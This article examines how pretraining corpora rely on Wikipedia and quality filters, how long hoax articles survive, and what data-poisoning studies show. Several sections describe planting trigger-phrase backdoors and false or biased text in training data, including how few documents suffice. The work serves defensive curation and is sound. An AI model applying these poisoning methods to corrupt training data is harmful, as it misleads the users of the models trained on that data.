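# Community and expert vetting as a model for curating pretraining data

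## How vetted text enters a training corpus

A large language model gets most of its knowledge of the world from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in document after document, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. The text used in this stage, called the pretraining corpus, is mostly web pages, and the rest is academic papers, computer code, books and encyclopedias. A recent corpus contains trillions of tokens.

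The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists factual inaccuracies among the defects that carry over from training text to a model's output. Corpus builders want accurate text but have no practical way to check it, so they usually rely on people who have already done some checking for their own reasons, especially the volunteers who write and police Wikipedia. How well this keeps errors out depends on what those people check, and on whether they reach a page before the corpus builder copies it.

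### From crawl to corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes step by step how the corpus was assembled. The team started with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. An extraction program removed the page code and kept the readable text. Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents.

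Deduplication came next. Two thirds of what remained were exact copies, and removing them brought the count to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies and repeated passages brought it to 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a similar reduction, from 184.9 billion crawled documents to 39.1 billion, almost all of it from removing exact duplicates.

The Olmo team's software then sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 bands by quality score. The last step, mixing, was to decide how much to take from each topic and band, and how much from sources outside the crawl. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on benchmark questions, and fitted a formula that predicts a mixture's score from its proportions. They chose the mixture with the best predicted score, subject to a limit on repetition. It contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76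 percent come from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs and 7 percent from code.

Nobody reads the documents at any point in this process. The final Olmo 3 mixture draws on 3.87 billion of them, which would take one person about 32,000 years to read at one minute each and 2,000 working hours a year. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, calls manual filtering at this scale impractically laborious, which seems fair. When people do check pages by hand, they may be checking for something other than truth. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text for which the team manually checked the copyright licences of the thousand largest web domains.

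### Taking Wikipedia whole, and taking it several times

The most direct way to use other people's checking is to copy the source they checked. Wikipedia's parent foundation makes this easy by publishing snapshots of the whole site. Ready-made versions also exist, such as FineWiki, which comes from the foundation's snapshot service, according to its entry in the references of *WRAP++* (2026). Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list the German part of FineWiki among their sources in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The mixture table of *Apertus* (2025) includes cleaned Wikipedia alongside the best-scoring third of filtered web text.

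The age of these copies varies widely. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, uses a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023. The small Turkish model described in *ufakzeka-1* (September 2026) uses one from August 2026. That snapshot and two recent web crawls together make up a quarter of the model's last training stage.

Wikipedia text may also get a lighter inspection than other text. In the Common Pile, a text-quality classifier with a very low bar was applied to pages from the open web but not to pages from Wikipedia and its sister sites, whose reputation took the place of that check. The wiki pages were still checked for language and length, and a program removed personal details such as e-mail addresses.

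Builders can also train the model on a trusted source more than once. Kandpal and colleagues repeated the Wikimedia text six times, making it 8.6 percent of all training tokens, but used only a quarter of the patent text, once. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) treats repeating small, good sources alongside web text that is used once as the realistic case to study. If the repeated source contains a false page, the model trains on that page six times too.

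The number of passes is not a measure of how carefully anyone had vetted the text, however. The Common Pile's openly licensed web pages also got six passes, as did its scientific preprints, which authors can post before any referee has seen them. The medical articles from PubMed Central got one. The team set the weights of the larger sources mainly by training a small model on each source alone and testing it on benchmarks, and assumed that the smaller sources were good.

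Not everyone gives Wikipedia extra weight. In the main Olmo 3 mixture, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent of tokens, and the model sees only about two thirds of their available text. The Olmo team says that valuable but small sources have little effect at this scale and belong in a later, shorter training stage. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), by contrast, uses a mixture with 6 percent Wikipedia for its small research models. Wikipedia's share depends heavily on how much other text is in the mixture.

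Some corpus builders take only the articles that Wikipedia's editors have graded highly. WikiText, one of the high-quality sources in *Repetition Mismatch*, consists of articles with "Good" or "Featured" status. These grades don't guarantee accuracy. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Good status for about five years before editors exposed the hoax in 2012.

### Filters that look for resemblance

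Corpus builders can copy Wikipedia, but they filter the billions of other pages with a classifier, a small model that gives each page a score. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the standard method. Builders train the classifier to distinguish a small set of documents regarded as good from a large set of ordinary crawled ones. They then score every crawled page by how strongly it resembles the good set and keep the top fraction.

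What a quality filter keeps depends on the examples of good text it learns from. In the early 2020s, these were often Wikipedia or similar text. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) reports that the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned from Wikipedia, books and a collection of selected web pages, and that Google's PaLM used a similar mix. According to *AboutMe* (2024), the filter for Meta's LLaMA favoured pages resembling those that Wikipedia articles cite.

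Current practice has moved away from this. The Olmo 3 filter uses question-and-answer text and chat transcripts as its good examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025) mixes pages that a language model rated highly with instruction data, educational materials and synthetic textbook-style text. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, was filtered with a classifier trained to imitate a language model's 0-to-5 ratings of pages for educational value. The classifier needs less compute than the language model.

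None of these recipes includes a step in which someone establishes whether a training example is true. Quality labels are often based on a page's source rather than the page itself. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes building an Arabic model, counts raw crawled text as low quality because of its "lack of curation". That is a reasonable assumption about crawled text on average, but it doesn't establish the quality of any particular page. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) relies on earlier filtering, treating a document's presence in several independently filtered corpora as a sign of quality. If the filters use similar criteria, their agreement mostly reflects those criteria.

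*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) provides the best direct evidence of what such filters respond to. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random web documents and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three widely used filters all gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. The FineWeb-Edu filter's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages for the other two rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. At the usual cut-off of 3, between 5 and 7 percent of documents, depending on the filter, failed in their original form but passed after rewriting. The rewritten versions had higher FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject areas.

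People also used the same educational scale to rate 100 documents, chosen because the two versions had scored so differently. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's ratings of the same documents. So part of the fault lies in the ratings the filters learn from, at least for documents like these.

The experiment is limited because the rewriting model will have altered some content despite its instructions, and no deliberately false pages were tested. But a test of truth should give nearly the same result when only the presentation changes, and these filters did not. Their design also suggests that they don't test truth, since a classifier of this kind scores a page's wording without looking anything up. These three take in at most 512 tokens at a time.

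A filter that selects for encyclopedic prose may not exclude hoaxes, because they tend to look like real articles. *HOAXPEDIA* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) compared 311 hoax Wikipedia articles with real ones on similar topics. The median sentence length was about 22 words in the hoaxes and 21 in the real articles, and the median reading grade was 9.5 against 9.4. *CORTEX* (2026) makes factual accuracy a separate criterion, but according to its comparison with four other web pipelines, two of them have no such criterion.

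### Checking before and after publication

Corpus builders rely on vetting that happens at different stages. At a journal, an editor sends a manuscript to specialists, and it is published only if it passes review. Expert-written encyclopedias work in much the same way but have far fewer articles than Wikipedia. Some text that experts review before publication reaches training corpora. The Common Pile, for example, contains journal articles and a directory of peer-reviewed books.

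Wikipedia publishes text before vetting it, a policy Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke describe as "publish first, ask questions later". Community vetting here means that an open group of volunteers may or may not examine an article once it is public. Publishing first is why Wikipedia covers so much, but it also means that a snapshot contains articles at every stage of checking, including some that nobody has examined since they appeared. With a refereed journal, a corpus builder at least knows that a check took place, however good or bad it was.

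### Hoaxes, vandalism and honest mistakes

False text can come from honest errors, vandalism or hoaxes. An honest error is a false statement by someone who believes it. Vandalism is deliberate damage to the encyclopedia, and much of it is obvious to any reader, such as obscenities or an emptied page. A hoax is a deliberate falsehood that its writer presents as real. Wikipedia's guidelines describe it as "a more obscure, less obvious form of vandalism".

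*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), the main study of the subject, distinguishes hoax articles from hoax facts. A hoax article is a whole page about something that does not exist, such as "Balboa Creole French", a language supposedly spoken on an island in California. A hoax fact is a deliberately false statement in a page about something real. The best-known example is the claim that people had suspected the American journalist John Seigenthaler of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. The distinction can blur, as when a call-centre worker in Glasgow wrote a page describing himself as a highly decorated army officer. The paper counts that page as a hoax article even though the man exists.

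A false sentence is equally bad for a model trained on it whether the writer meant to deceive or made an honest mistake. The distinction matters more for what researchers can measure. Wikipedia's editors can tag a whole page as a suspected hoax, but at the time of the study they had no way to tag one false statement in an otherwise sound article. Hoax articles therefore leave a record that researchers can count, while most hoax facts and honest errors do not. Figures about hoax articles may be a poor guide to these other kinds of false text.

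### The life of a hoax article

A hoax article is created in the same way as any other article. Since January 2006, the English Wikipedia has required a user account to create a page. The new page then appears on a list that trusted editors watch. In a check called patrol, which began in November 2007, an editor tries to judge whether the article is truthful, and either marks it as legitimate or flags it by pasting a warning template into the text. Editors use separate templates for blatant hoaxes and less obvious ones.

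In the 2016 data, editors had patrolled 80 percent of new articles within an hour and 95 percent within a day. Eight years later, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke describe the process as permanently in backlog. They give no timings, so it is unclear whether patrol has slowed or the backlog consists of the few articles that always took longer to patrol.

Editors catch most known hoaxes at patrol. The rest enter the encyclopedia as apparently checked articles, which any editor may flag later. Kumar and colleagues define survival time as the interval between patrol and flagging. A typical hoax gets little editing during that interval. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke could recover revision histories for 164 hoaxes, and the bursts of editing in them fall near the beginning and the end, with very few in the middle.

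Editors discuss each flagged article. They remove the template from those that turn out to be real and delete the others. Of the deleted articles, 88 percent are gone within a day of being flagged and 99 percent within a month. The study found 21,218 articles that had been created, patrolled, flagged and deleted, a count that excludes any hoax nobody has flagged.

Deleting a page removes it from the live site, but not from earlier snapshots or any corpus built from them.

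## Why little-read subjects are the exposed part of a corpus

A false Wikipedia page with ten readers a month misleads at most ten people a month, so editors with more work than time can reasonably leave it until later. A corpus builder can't reason the same way, because a model trains on every page from the same source equally often, regardless of readership.

Popularity does affect a web corpus through how much people write about each subject. Thousands of sites discuss a common disease, while only a handful discuss a rare one. Deduplication narrows the gap a little by removing copies of much-quoted text, but it leaves independently written pages in place. As a result, although the corpus contains many true statements to counter a false one about the common disease, it may contain almost none to counter a false one about the rare disease.

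This matters only if a fairly small number of false documents can change a model that also trains on billions of others, and if they can do so more easily where true documents are scarce. Researchers have tested both conditions by planting text in training data, which they call poisoning.

### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bigger corpus dilutes bad text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. To each training set they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

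Planting 100 documents failed. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but still wrote normally without it. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The outcome depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their proportion. The team saw the same pattern in a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that effect.

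This evidence does not show how many pages it takes to teach a model a false belief. Souly and colleagues trained a model to react to a trigger phrase, and presumably nothing else in the corpus showed what should follow that phrase. An invented village is similar because no other page contradicts it, whereas every page that gives the right founding date for a famous company contradicts a wrong one. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to hoax articles about invented subjects than to false facts about well-known ones, but that is a guess. The team also did not test whether the behaviour survives the later stages of training, and their largest corpus was less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's.

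If the figure of 250 applied here, a single hoax article would fall far short of it, even with the Common Pile's six passes over Wikimedia text. A hoax that other sites have copied and reworded, or an organised campaign, could get much closer.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing belief because it used no trigger. The researchers planted short passages that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models without planted text did so 52 to 55 percent of the time. The table gives the increase over that baseline, in percentage points, before and after instruction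 tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to answer requests.

| Planted share of tokens | 65M model, before tuning | 65M model, after tuning | 1.3B model, before tuning | 1.3B model, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The two models are close when compared by the number of planted tokens. About 260,000 moved the small model by 9.5 points, and about 520,000 moved the large one by 11.2. The larger model looks much more susceptible at the lowest share because it trained on twenty times as much text, so the same share meant twenty times as many planted tokens. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that the count matters more than the proportion. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a similar dependence at a later stage of training, where false claims introduced through user feedback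 had a statistically significant effect starting at 100 samples.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger model, which is somewhat reassuring. But the experiment concerned opinions about famous companies such as Boeing, and the web has plenty of other text about them, so we can infer little from it about a subject with only four pages.

Graf and colleagues also simulated what Olmo 3's filters would do to pages with planted text in their comment sections. About 5.5 percent of those pages survived, compared with 7.2 percent of the same pages with their original comments, so the filters hardly distinguished between the two.

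### Rare facts are harder to learn and easier to displace

One objection is that models learn rare facts badly, so they ought to learn rare falsehoods badly too. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain the mechanism in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Each training step adjusts the model slightly towards the text it is being trained on. The expected adjustment from a given fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later steps on more common material can overwrite it. By this reasoning, a hoax page that appears once in the training data will often leave no retrievable trace.

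That is probably true of many individual hoax pages. But the true pages on an obscure subject have the same weakness, and Badhe and colleagues report that models often answer questions about rare subjects fluently and wrongly instead of expressing uncertainty. The useful comparison is between the amounts of false and true text on a subject.

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared well-known and obscure subjects. They chose ten pairs from the same fields, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor, and used search frequency and Wikipedia page views to decide which subject in each pair was more obscure. They changed one detail (a date, a place or a name) in each accurate article and produced many reworded versions with the same error. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an already trained model, on questions and answers drawn from these versions.

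After 200 samples, the rate of wrong answers had risen by 34.9 percentage points for the well-known subjects and by 53.6 points for the obscure ones. Causing the same damage took about 40 percent fewer samples for an obscure subject. General ability barely changed. The score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell from 68.3 to 67.1 after 250 samples aimed at well-known subjects. A builder who checks a corpus by training a model and running benchmarks would probably miss this kind of error.

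Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores a well-known fact in several overlapping ways, so damage to one leaves the others working. Smaller models and compressed models were easier to corrupt, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

This is the most direct evidence that obscure subjects are more exposed, but it has two large gaps. First, fine-tuning concentrates the false text at the end of training, whereas a hoax in a pretraining corpus is scattered among unrelated documents. The team partly addressed this by diluting the planted text with up to 99 parts of clean text, and the difference between well-known and obscure subjects remained. Second, the clean text was general Wikipedia material, so the experiment does not show how many true documents about Lattice Semiconductor would have offset the false text about it.

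Some evidence on that point comes from models trained in the usual way, with nothing planted in their data. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected and looked for little-documented facts on which sources disagree. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The team wrote 1,094 questions from these disagreements and tested 32 models that could not search the web. The best model gave both accounts for 52.4 percent of the questions and only one for 45.3 percent.

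The team also counted the documents supporting each account. Models tended to favour the account with more documents, and were more likely to give both when the less common one had more support. These are correlations, and reputable sources backed both accounts in every question, so the study did not test how models handle hoaxes. Still, if models tend to retain the better-documented version, four false pages could outweigh three true ones. An invented subject such as Balboa Creole French may have only false pages, because nobody writes that it does not exist until someone has exposed the hoax.

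The same reasoning applies to languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues point out that planted text could more easily become a large share of the existing text in such a language, but they did not test this.

A builder could try to limit the influence of anything rare. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analyse a version of this idea in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, using a simplified statistical model in which a cap τ limits how much any one example can affect the result. A low cap discards information from sound but unusual examples, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high cap lets bad examples affect the result more, which causes an error proportional to ετ^γ, where ε is the share of bad text. Balancing the two errors leaves a loss of overall quality proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

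The number β is smaller when more of the useful information lies in unusual examples, and the smaller β is, the more damage a small share of bad text does. The theory describes a model's overall quality, not its beliefs on any one subject, but it shows why a builder can't discount all rare material without also losing the rare truths.

### What false text changes besides the answer

In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on text that named the wrong capital for certain countries, with 1,000 false statements for each country. In direct comparisons between the correct and wrong capitals, the models preferred the wrong one in 96 to 100 percent of cases on average. So well-known facts are also vulnerable if there are enough false statements about them.

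Tian and Rizoiu then used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards by a fixed rule. The rule selected the planted wrong capital only 1.7 to 14.4 points more often than after matching training on true statements. But overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and in some models much of the loss came from errors unrelated to the planted capital.

Their second experiment used real misinformation from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, and then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after the false posts, 3 of 36 after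 the corrected ones and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed more than half of the false answers.

A model can repeat a false claim from an obscure Wikipedia page when answering a question about something else, so people can be misled without opening the page. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false claims. This weakens the argument that obscure falsehoods can be ignored because people who never read about a subject will never ask a model about it.

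Corrective training did not reliably repair the damage. In one version of the capitals experiment, the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones, then trained the model on the correct capitals. It again preferred the right answer in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but it chose the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model that had not been trained on the false statements chose the right card 88.4 percent of the time after the same corrective training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, most of the ability came back. A subject with no true documents looks more like the first case, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

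The doses in this work were very high. The bushfire posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text, far more than any hoax would in pretraining. The bushfire and repair experiments also each used one model, with three runs per condition. The results are better evidence of the kind of damage false text can do than of how likely that damage is.

Such damage would matter most in medicine. According to Tian and Rizoiu, Alber and colleagues compared poisoned models with matching unpoisoned ones in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), and had clinical reviewers judge the harm in generated passages without knowing which model had produced them. For medical text, the reviewers' judgments are a better measure than the probability of a single sentence, because a passage can be dangerous in ways that no prepared question anticipates.

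### An invented disease, and the difference between training and search

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in blog posts and in preprints under a made-up author's name. The preprints stated outright that they were entirely made up. According to Smithsonian Magazine, in 2025 ChatGPT might suggest the condition to someone who described only sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. In a May 2026 Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that chatbots went through conjunctivitis and allergies first and reached bixonimania after ruling those out.

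The chatbots may have found Osmanovic Thunström's texts by searching the web, so this does not prove that a few documents can plant a disease in a model through pretraining. She attributes the result to Common Crawl. She also mentions that many chatbots search the web while answering, but she offers no test that would separate the two routes. She remembers noticing "immediately" that the systems had picked up her texts, which fits live search better, since training text is usually months old by the time a model is released.

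A proper test would compare, with search turned off, a model whose training text predates the first blog post with one whose training text includes it. This test is unusually easy because the word is invented, and anyone with an open corpus can search it for "bixonimania". Without such a test, the case is good evidence that chatbots repeat planted text, but only weak evidence that they learned it in pretraining.

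It also shows how one invention can spread across several documents. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org, reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a search for the condition could have turned up blog posts, preprints and a journal article, all traceable to one person's invention. A corpus builder who counted these as separate confirmations would have overestimated how well documented the subject was.

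### Ranking subjects by exposure

The evidence above suggests that a builder with limited reviewing time should prioritize subjects by the number of independent documents, the number of active reviewers and the harm a false statement could do. The following is one rough, untested way to rank them.

1. List the subjects from the corpus itself, using page titles and the names that pages mention. A ready-made list will leave out invented subjects. The subjects must be narrow, since the 24 topics used for Olmo 3 would put rare and common diseases together.
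2. Count the independent documents on each subject (D), leaving out the page under review. Documents that copy or rely on one another count once. Pan and colleagues have a method that makes the comparison affordable: software groups pages by topic and by shared names, and a language model then compares only pages that have one or the other in common.
3. Count the people other than the page's author who have made a substantive edit or comment on the subject's pages in the past year (R). Where no record exists, the count is zero. That will be the usual case, because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, by Graf and colleagues' figure.
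4. Score the harm from 1 to 10 (H), supposing that a model repeats a false statement and somebody acts on it. The score should allow for people who never asked about the subject by name, such as a patient who only described symptoms.

The builder can then calculate an exposure score:

E = H × m/(m + D) × (1 − p)^R

Here m is the number of training passes over the false page, and p is the chance that any one reviewer catches it before the builder copies it. The middle term is the false page's share of the text on its subject, assuming each of the other documents gets one pass. The last term is the chance that every reviewer misses the page. This assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, which is optimistic because people who read the same plausible page may all miss the same error.

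The table applies the formula to four imaginary subjects, with p set at 0.1.

| Subject | D | R | H | E with one pass | E with six passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare eye disease | 4 | 2 | 10 | 1.62 | 4.86 |
| Vanished village | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Minor living politician | 20 | 3 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Common eye disease | 5,000 | 40 | 10 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Repeating a trusted source raises the politician's score almost fivefold but less than doubles the village's, because the village page already made up half the text on its subject. A wholly invented subject has no independent documents and usually no reviewers, so its score equals its harm rating, the highest value the formula allows.

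The value of p is a guess, and the ranking can depend on it. With p at 0.5, the rare disease and the village tie at 0.50 for a single pass. A builder should try several values and give priority to the subjects that stay near the top. The ranking also misses poorly covered topics within popular subjects. A corpus may have thousands of pages about a famous actor but only two that mention the actor's childhood, and a false sentence about that childhood is as exposed as a page about the village. For high-harm subjects, counting the documents behind individual claims is also worthwhile.

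## How long false content survives

A false page enters a corpus only if it is still on the site when someone takes the snapshot, so a corpus builder needs to know how long such pages last. The exposure score above used a guess for the chance that a reviewer catches a false page in time. For Wikipedia, at least, researchers have measured the survival of hoax articles, citations to withdrawn scientific papers, and small false statements that a philosopher planted as a test.

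Editors flagged most known hoax articles within an hour, while half of the citations to withdrawn papers lasted more than three and a half years. Part of that difference is real, and the rest comes from when each study starts measuring and how it treats cases nobody corrected.

### Hoax articles that editors found

Kumar and colleagues measured the time between patrol and flagging for their 21,218 hoax articles. Editors flagged 90 percent within an hour, which in practice means during patrol. The total rose to 92 percent after a day, 94 percent after a week and 96 percent after a month. About 1 percent lasted more than a year.

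A hoax that survives its first day has a 90 percent chance of lasting another day, a 50 percent chance of lasting another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting another year. The longer a hoax survives, the less likely editors are to flag it on any given day. Between the end of the first day and the end of the first week, editors flagged about 5 percent of the remaining hoaxes per day. The rate was under 2 percent a day over the rest of the first month, and about 0.4 percent or less over the rest of the first year.

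Editors remove the clumsy hoaxes first, so the detection rate would fall with age even if no individual hoax became harder to spot. Attention also drops after patrol, which is the only routine check an article gets. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. A hoax may last because its writer was skilful, or because the patroller was careless and few people read the page afterwards. The difference matters when designing a second check, which should catch the carelessly patrolled hoaxes but may well miss the skilful ones.

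### The hoaxes missing from the count

These percentages leave out hoaxes that nobody had flagged when the researchers gathered their data, and these are often the long-lived ones. Hoaxes created late in the period could be counted only if they were short-lived. For example, a page created two years before the data ended had to last less than two years. Both effects make hoaxes look shorter-lived than they are.

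Survival studies normally include cases that are still uncorrected when the study ends. These are called censored observations, and they are useful because researchers know the minimum time each one lasted. Kumar and colleagues could not include such cases because nobody has a list of undiscovered hoaxes.

Undiscovered hoaxes would change some of the published figures much more than others. One percent of the 21,218 hoaxes, or about 212, lasted more than a year. If the site also held 1,000 undiscovered hoaxes, all more than a year old, the share lasting more than a year would be 1,212 out of 22,218, or 5.5 percent, more than five times the published figure. The share flagged within an hour would fall only from 90 to 86 percent. So it is safe to believe that editors catch most hoaxes quickly, but the 1 percent is better read as a minimum.

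The 1,000 is an invented number. Nobody knows the real one, but it was above zero, because the team's hoax classifier found an unflagged biography of a supposed popcorn entrepreneur that had been on the site for 6 years and 11 months. Outsiders can't easily recalculate the survival curve with better assumptions. Wikipedia had permanently deleted most of the articles, so the team studied them under a non-disclosure agreement and published only a smaller set, according to Stanford SNAP's dataset page, *Wikipedia hoaxes*.

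In February 2026, a Wikipedia editor nominated the biography of Jacob Isaacson for deletion. Isaacson was a fictional American composer whom the musician Matt Eaton had invented for a festival performance in 2008. According to *seventeen year wikipedia hoax* (2026), the editor's own account, the page had lasted 17 years and 238 days. It was almost eight years old when the 2016 study came out, but the study could not have counted it because the hoax was still undiscovered. Any snapshot of the English Wikipedia from July 2008 to early 2026 should contain the page, including the March 2023 snapshot that the Olmo 3 team used.

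Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of known hoaxes, and the longest documented survival on it has risen steadily.

| Hoax | Found | Time on the site |
|---|---|---|
| "Pikes on Cliffs" | by early 2015 | 9 years, 8½ months |
| "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god | March 2015 | slightly longer |
| Article by two fraternity brothers | September 2015 | 10 years, 1 month |
| "The Gates of Saturn", an invented television show | August 2020 | 14 years, 5 months |
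| "Mustelodon", an invented mammal | August 2020 | 14 years, 9 months |
| Jacob Isaacson | February 2026 | 17 years, 238 days |

The figures for the first two come from The Journal, an Irish news site. Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years* covers the third. The Signpost (2020), the newspaper about Wikipedia written by its volunteers, covers the two from August 2020.

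The fraternity brothers' article, "Mustelodon" and "The Gates of Saturn" all appeared between August 2005 and March 2006, counting back from the dates of discovery. The record rose by more than four years between 2015 and 2020 mainly because editors took that much longer to find the last two. A hoax from 2005 that is still undiscovered would now be about 21 years old, but the list can't include it. These durations show how long false content can survive, but not how long it typically does.

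### What accumulates in a snapshot

The number of hoaxes present on the day of the snapshot matters more to a corpus builder than the number created each year. If hoaxes are created at a steady rate, the average number present equals the number created per year multiplied by their average lifetime in years, a standard result from queueing theory.

Suppose people create 1,000 hoaxes a year, and editors find them on the timetable Kumar and colleagues reported. The study gives how many hoaxes fell in each lifetime range but not the average lifetime within each range, so the lifetimes below are assumptions.

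| Time from patrol to flagging | Hoaxes per year | Assumed average lifetime | Pages in an average snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 900 | 1 hour | 0.1 |
| An hour to a day | 20 | 12 hours | 0.03 |
| A day to a week | 20 | 4 days | 0.2 |
| A week to a month | 20 | 18 days | 1 |
| A month to a year | 30 | 5 months | 12.5 |
| Over a year | 10 | 5 years | 50 |

The 900 hoaxes that last an hour are online for a combined 900 hours a year, about a tenth of a year, so a snapshot contains a tenth of a page from them on average. The 10 that last five years contribute 50 pages. They are 1 percent of the hoaxes created but 78 percent of those in the snapshot.

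The five-year average is the weakest assumption. If the average were two years, the last row would contribute 20 pages, still more than all the other rows combined. Counting the time pages wait before patrol would add a little to every row.

Undiscovered hoaxes would add many more. If another 10 hoaxes are created each year and editors never find them, the snapshot contains 150 of them after 15 years. The total keeps growing instead of leveling off, so a later snapshot of the same site contains more hoaxes than an earlier one.

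People probably created more than 1,000 hoaxes a year. The long-lived hoaxes in the study appeared over a little more than seven years. If the whole collection covers the same period, people created almost 3,000 a year, and the table's total of about 64 pages rises to just under 200. That is a tiny number in an encyclopedia with millions of articles, but it is still a concern because, as the previous section explained, a page about an invented subject may be the only text on that subject in the whole corpus.

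The claim that Wikipedia catches 90 percent of hoaxes within an hour is true but of almost no use to a corpus builder. If editors caught those 900 pages in a minute instead of an hour, the average snapshot would contain only 0.1 fewer hoax pages. It would contain ten fewer if they cut the average life of the 10 longest-lived hoaxes from five years to four.

### Traffic and survival

An obvious explanation for long survival is that almost nobody reads the page. Jacob Isaacson's biography had fewer than one human view a day, and no other article linked to it. By contrast, Business Insider reported that Bill Maas, one of the two fraternity brothers behind the ten-year hoax, spent at least two years trying with friends to slip a line into the page of a professional football player of the same name, and editors deleted it every time.

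The link between a hoax's readership and its quick removal is much weaker than these stories suggest. Kumar and colleagues compared average daily views with survival time for the 1,175 hoaxes that had lasted at least a week. The rank correlation was −0.23, where −1 would mean that hoaxes with more readers always disappeared sooner and 0 would mean no relation. More popular hoaxes did tend to disappear sooner, but differences in traffic accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in how the hoaxes ranked by survival. Some lasted despite large audiences. Before anyone flagged them, 375 hoaxes had collected more than 1,000 views and 24 more than 10,000.

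Kumar and colleagues also tested whether editors catch hoaxes after roughly the same total number of views. They rejected the idea because longer-lived hoaxes had more total views. That test is less decisive than it looks, because a hoax that lasts longer through luck alone also collects more views.

If every view carried the same small chance of exposing a hoax, the large differences in traffic between these pages should produce a correlation of roughly −0.6 (a back-of-envelope figure that assumes log-normal traffic). The measured correlation of −0.23 is far weaker. The chance that a reader exposes the hoax probably varies a great deal from page to page, which would make page views a poor measure of scrutiny. Part of the gap may also arise because the sample omits hoaxes that nobody has found. If most of those have very few readers, as Isaacson's page did, obscurity protects hoaxes better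 than −0.23 implies.

Low traffic is also normal on Wikipedia. Kumar and colleagues paired each hoax in their sample with a random real article created on the same day. The median hoax had 3 views a day, and the median real article had 3.5. Dropping every page with fewer than ten views a day would remove 86 percent of the hoaxes and 85 percent of the real articles, so a rule based on page views can't pick out the pages that need checking.

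### Citations to retracted papers

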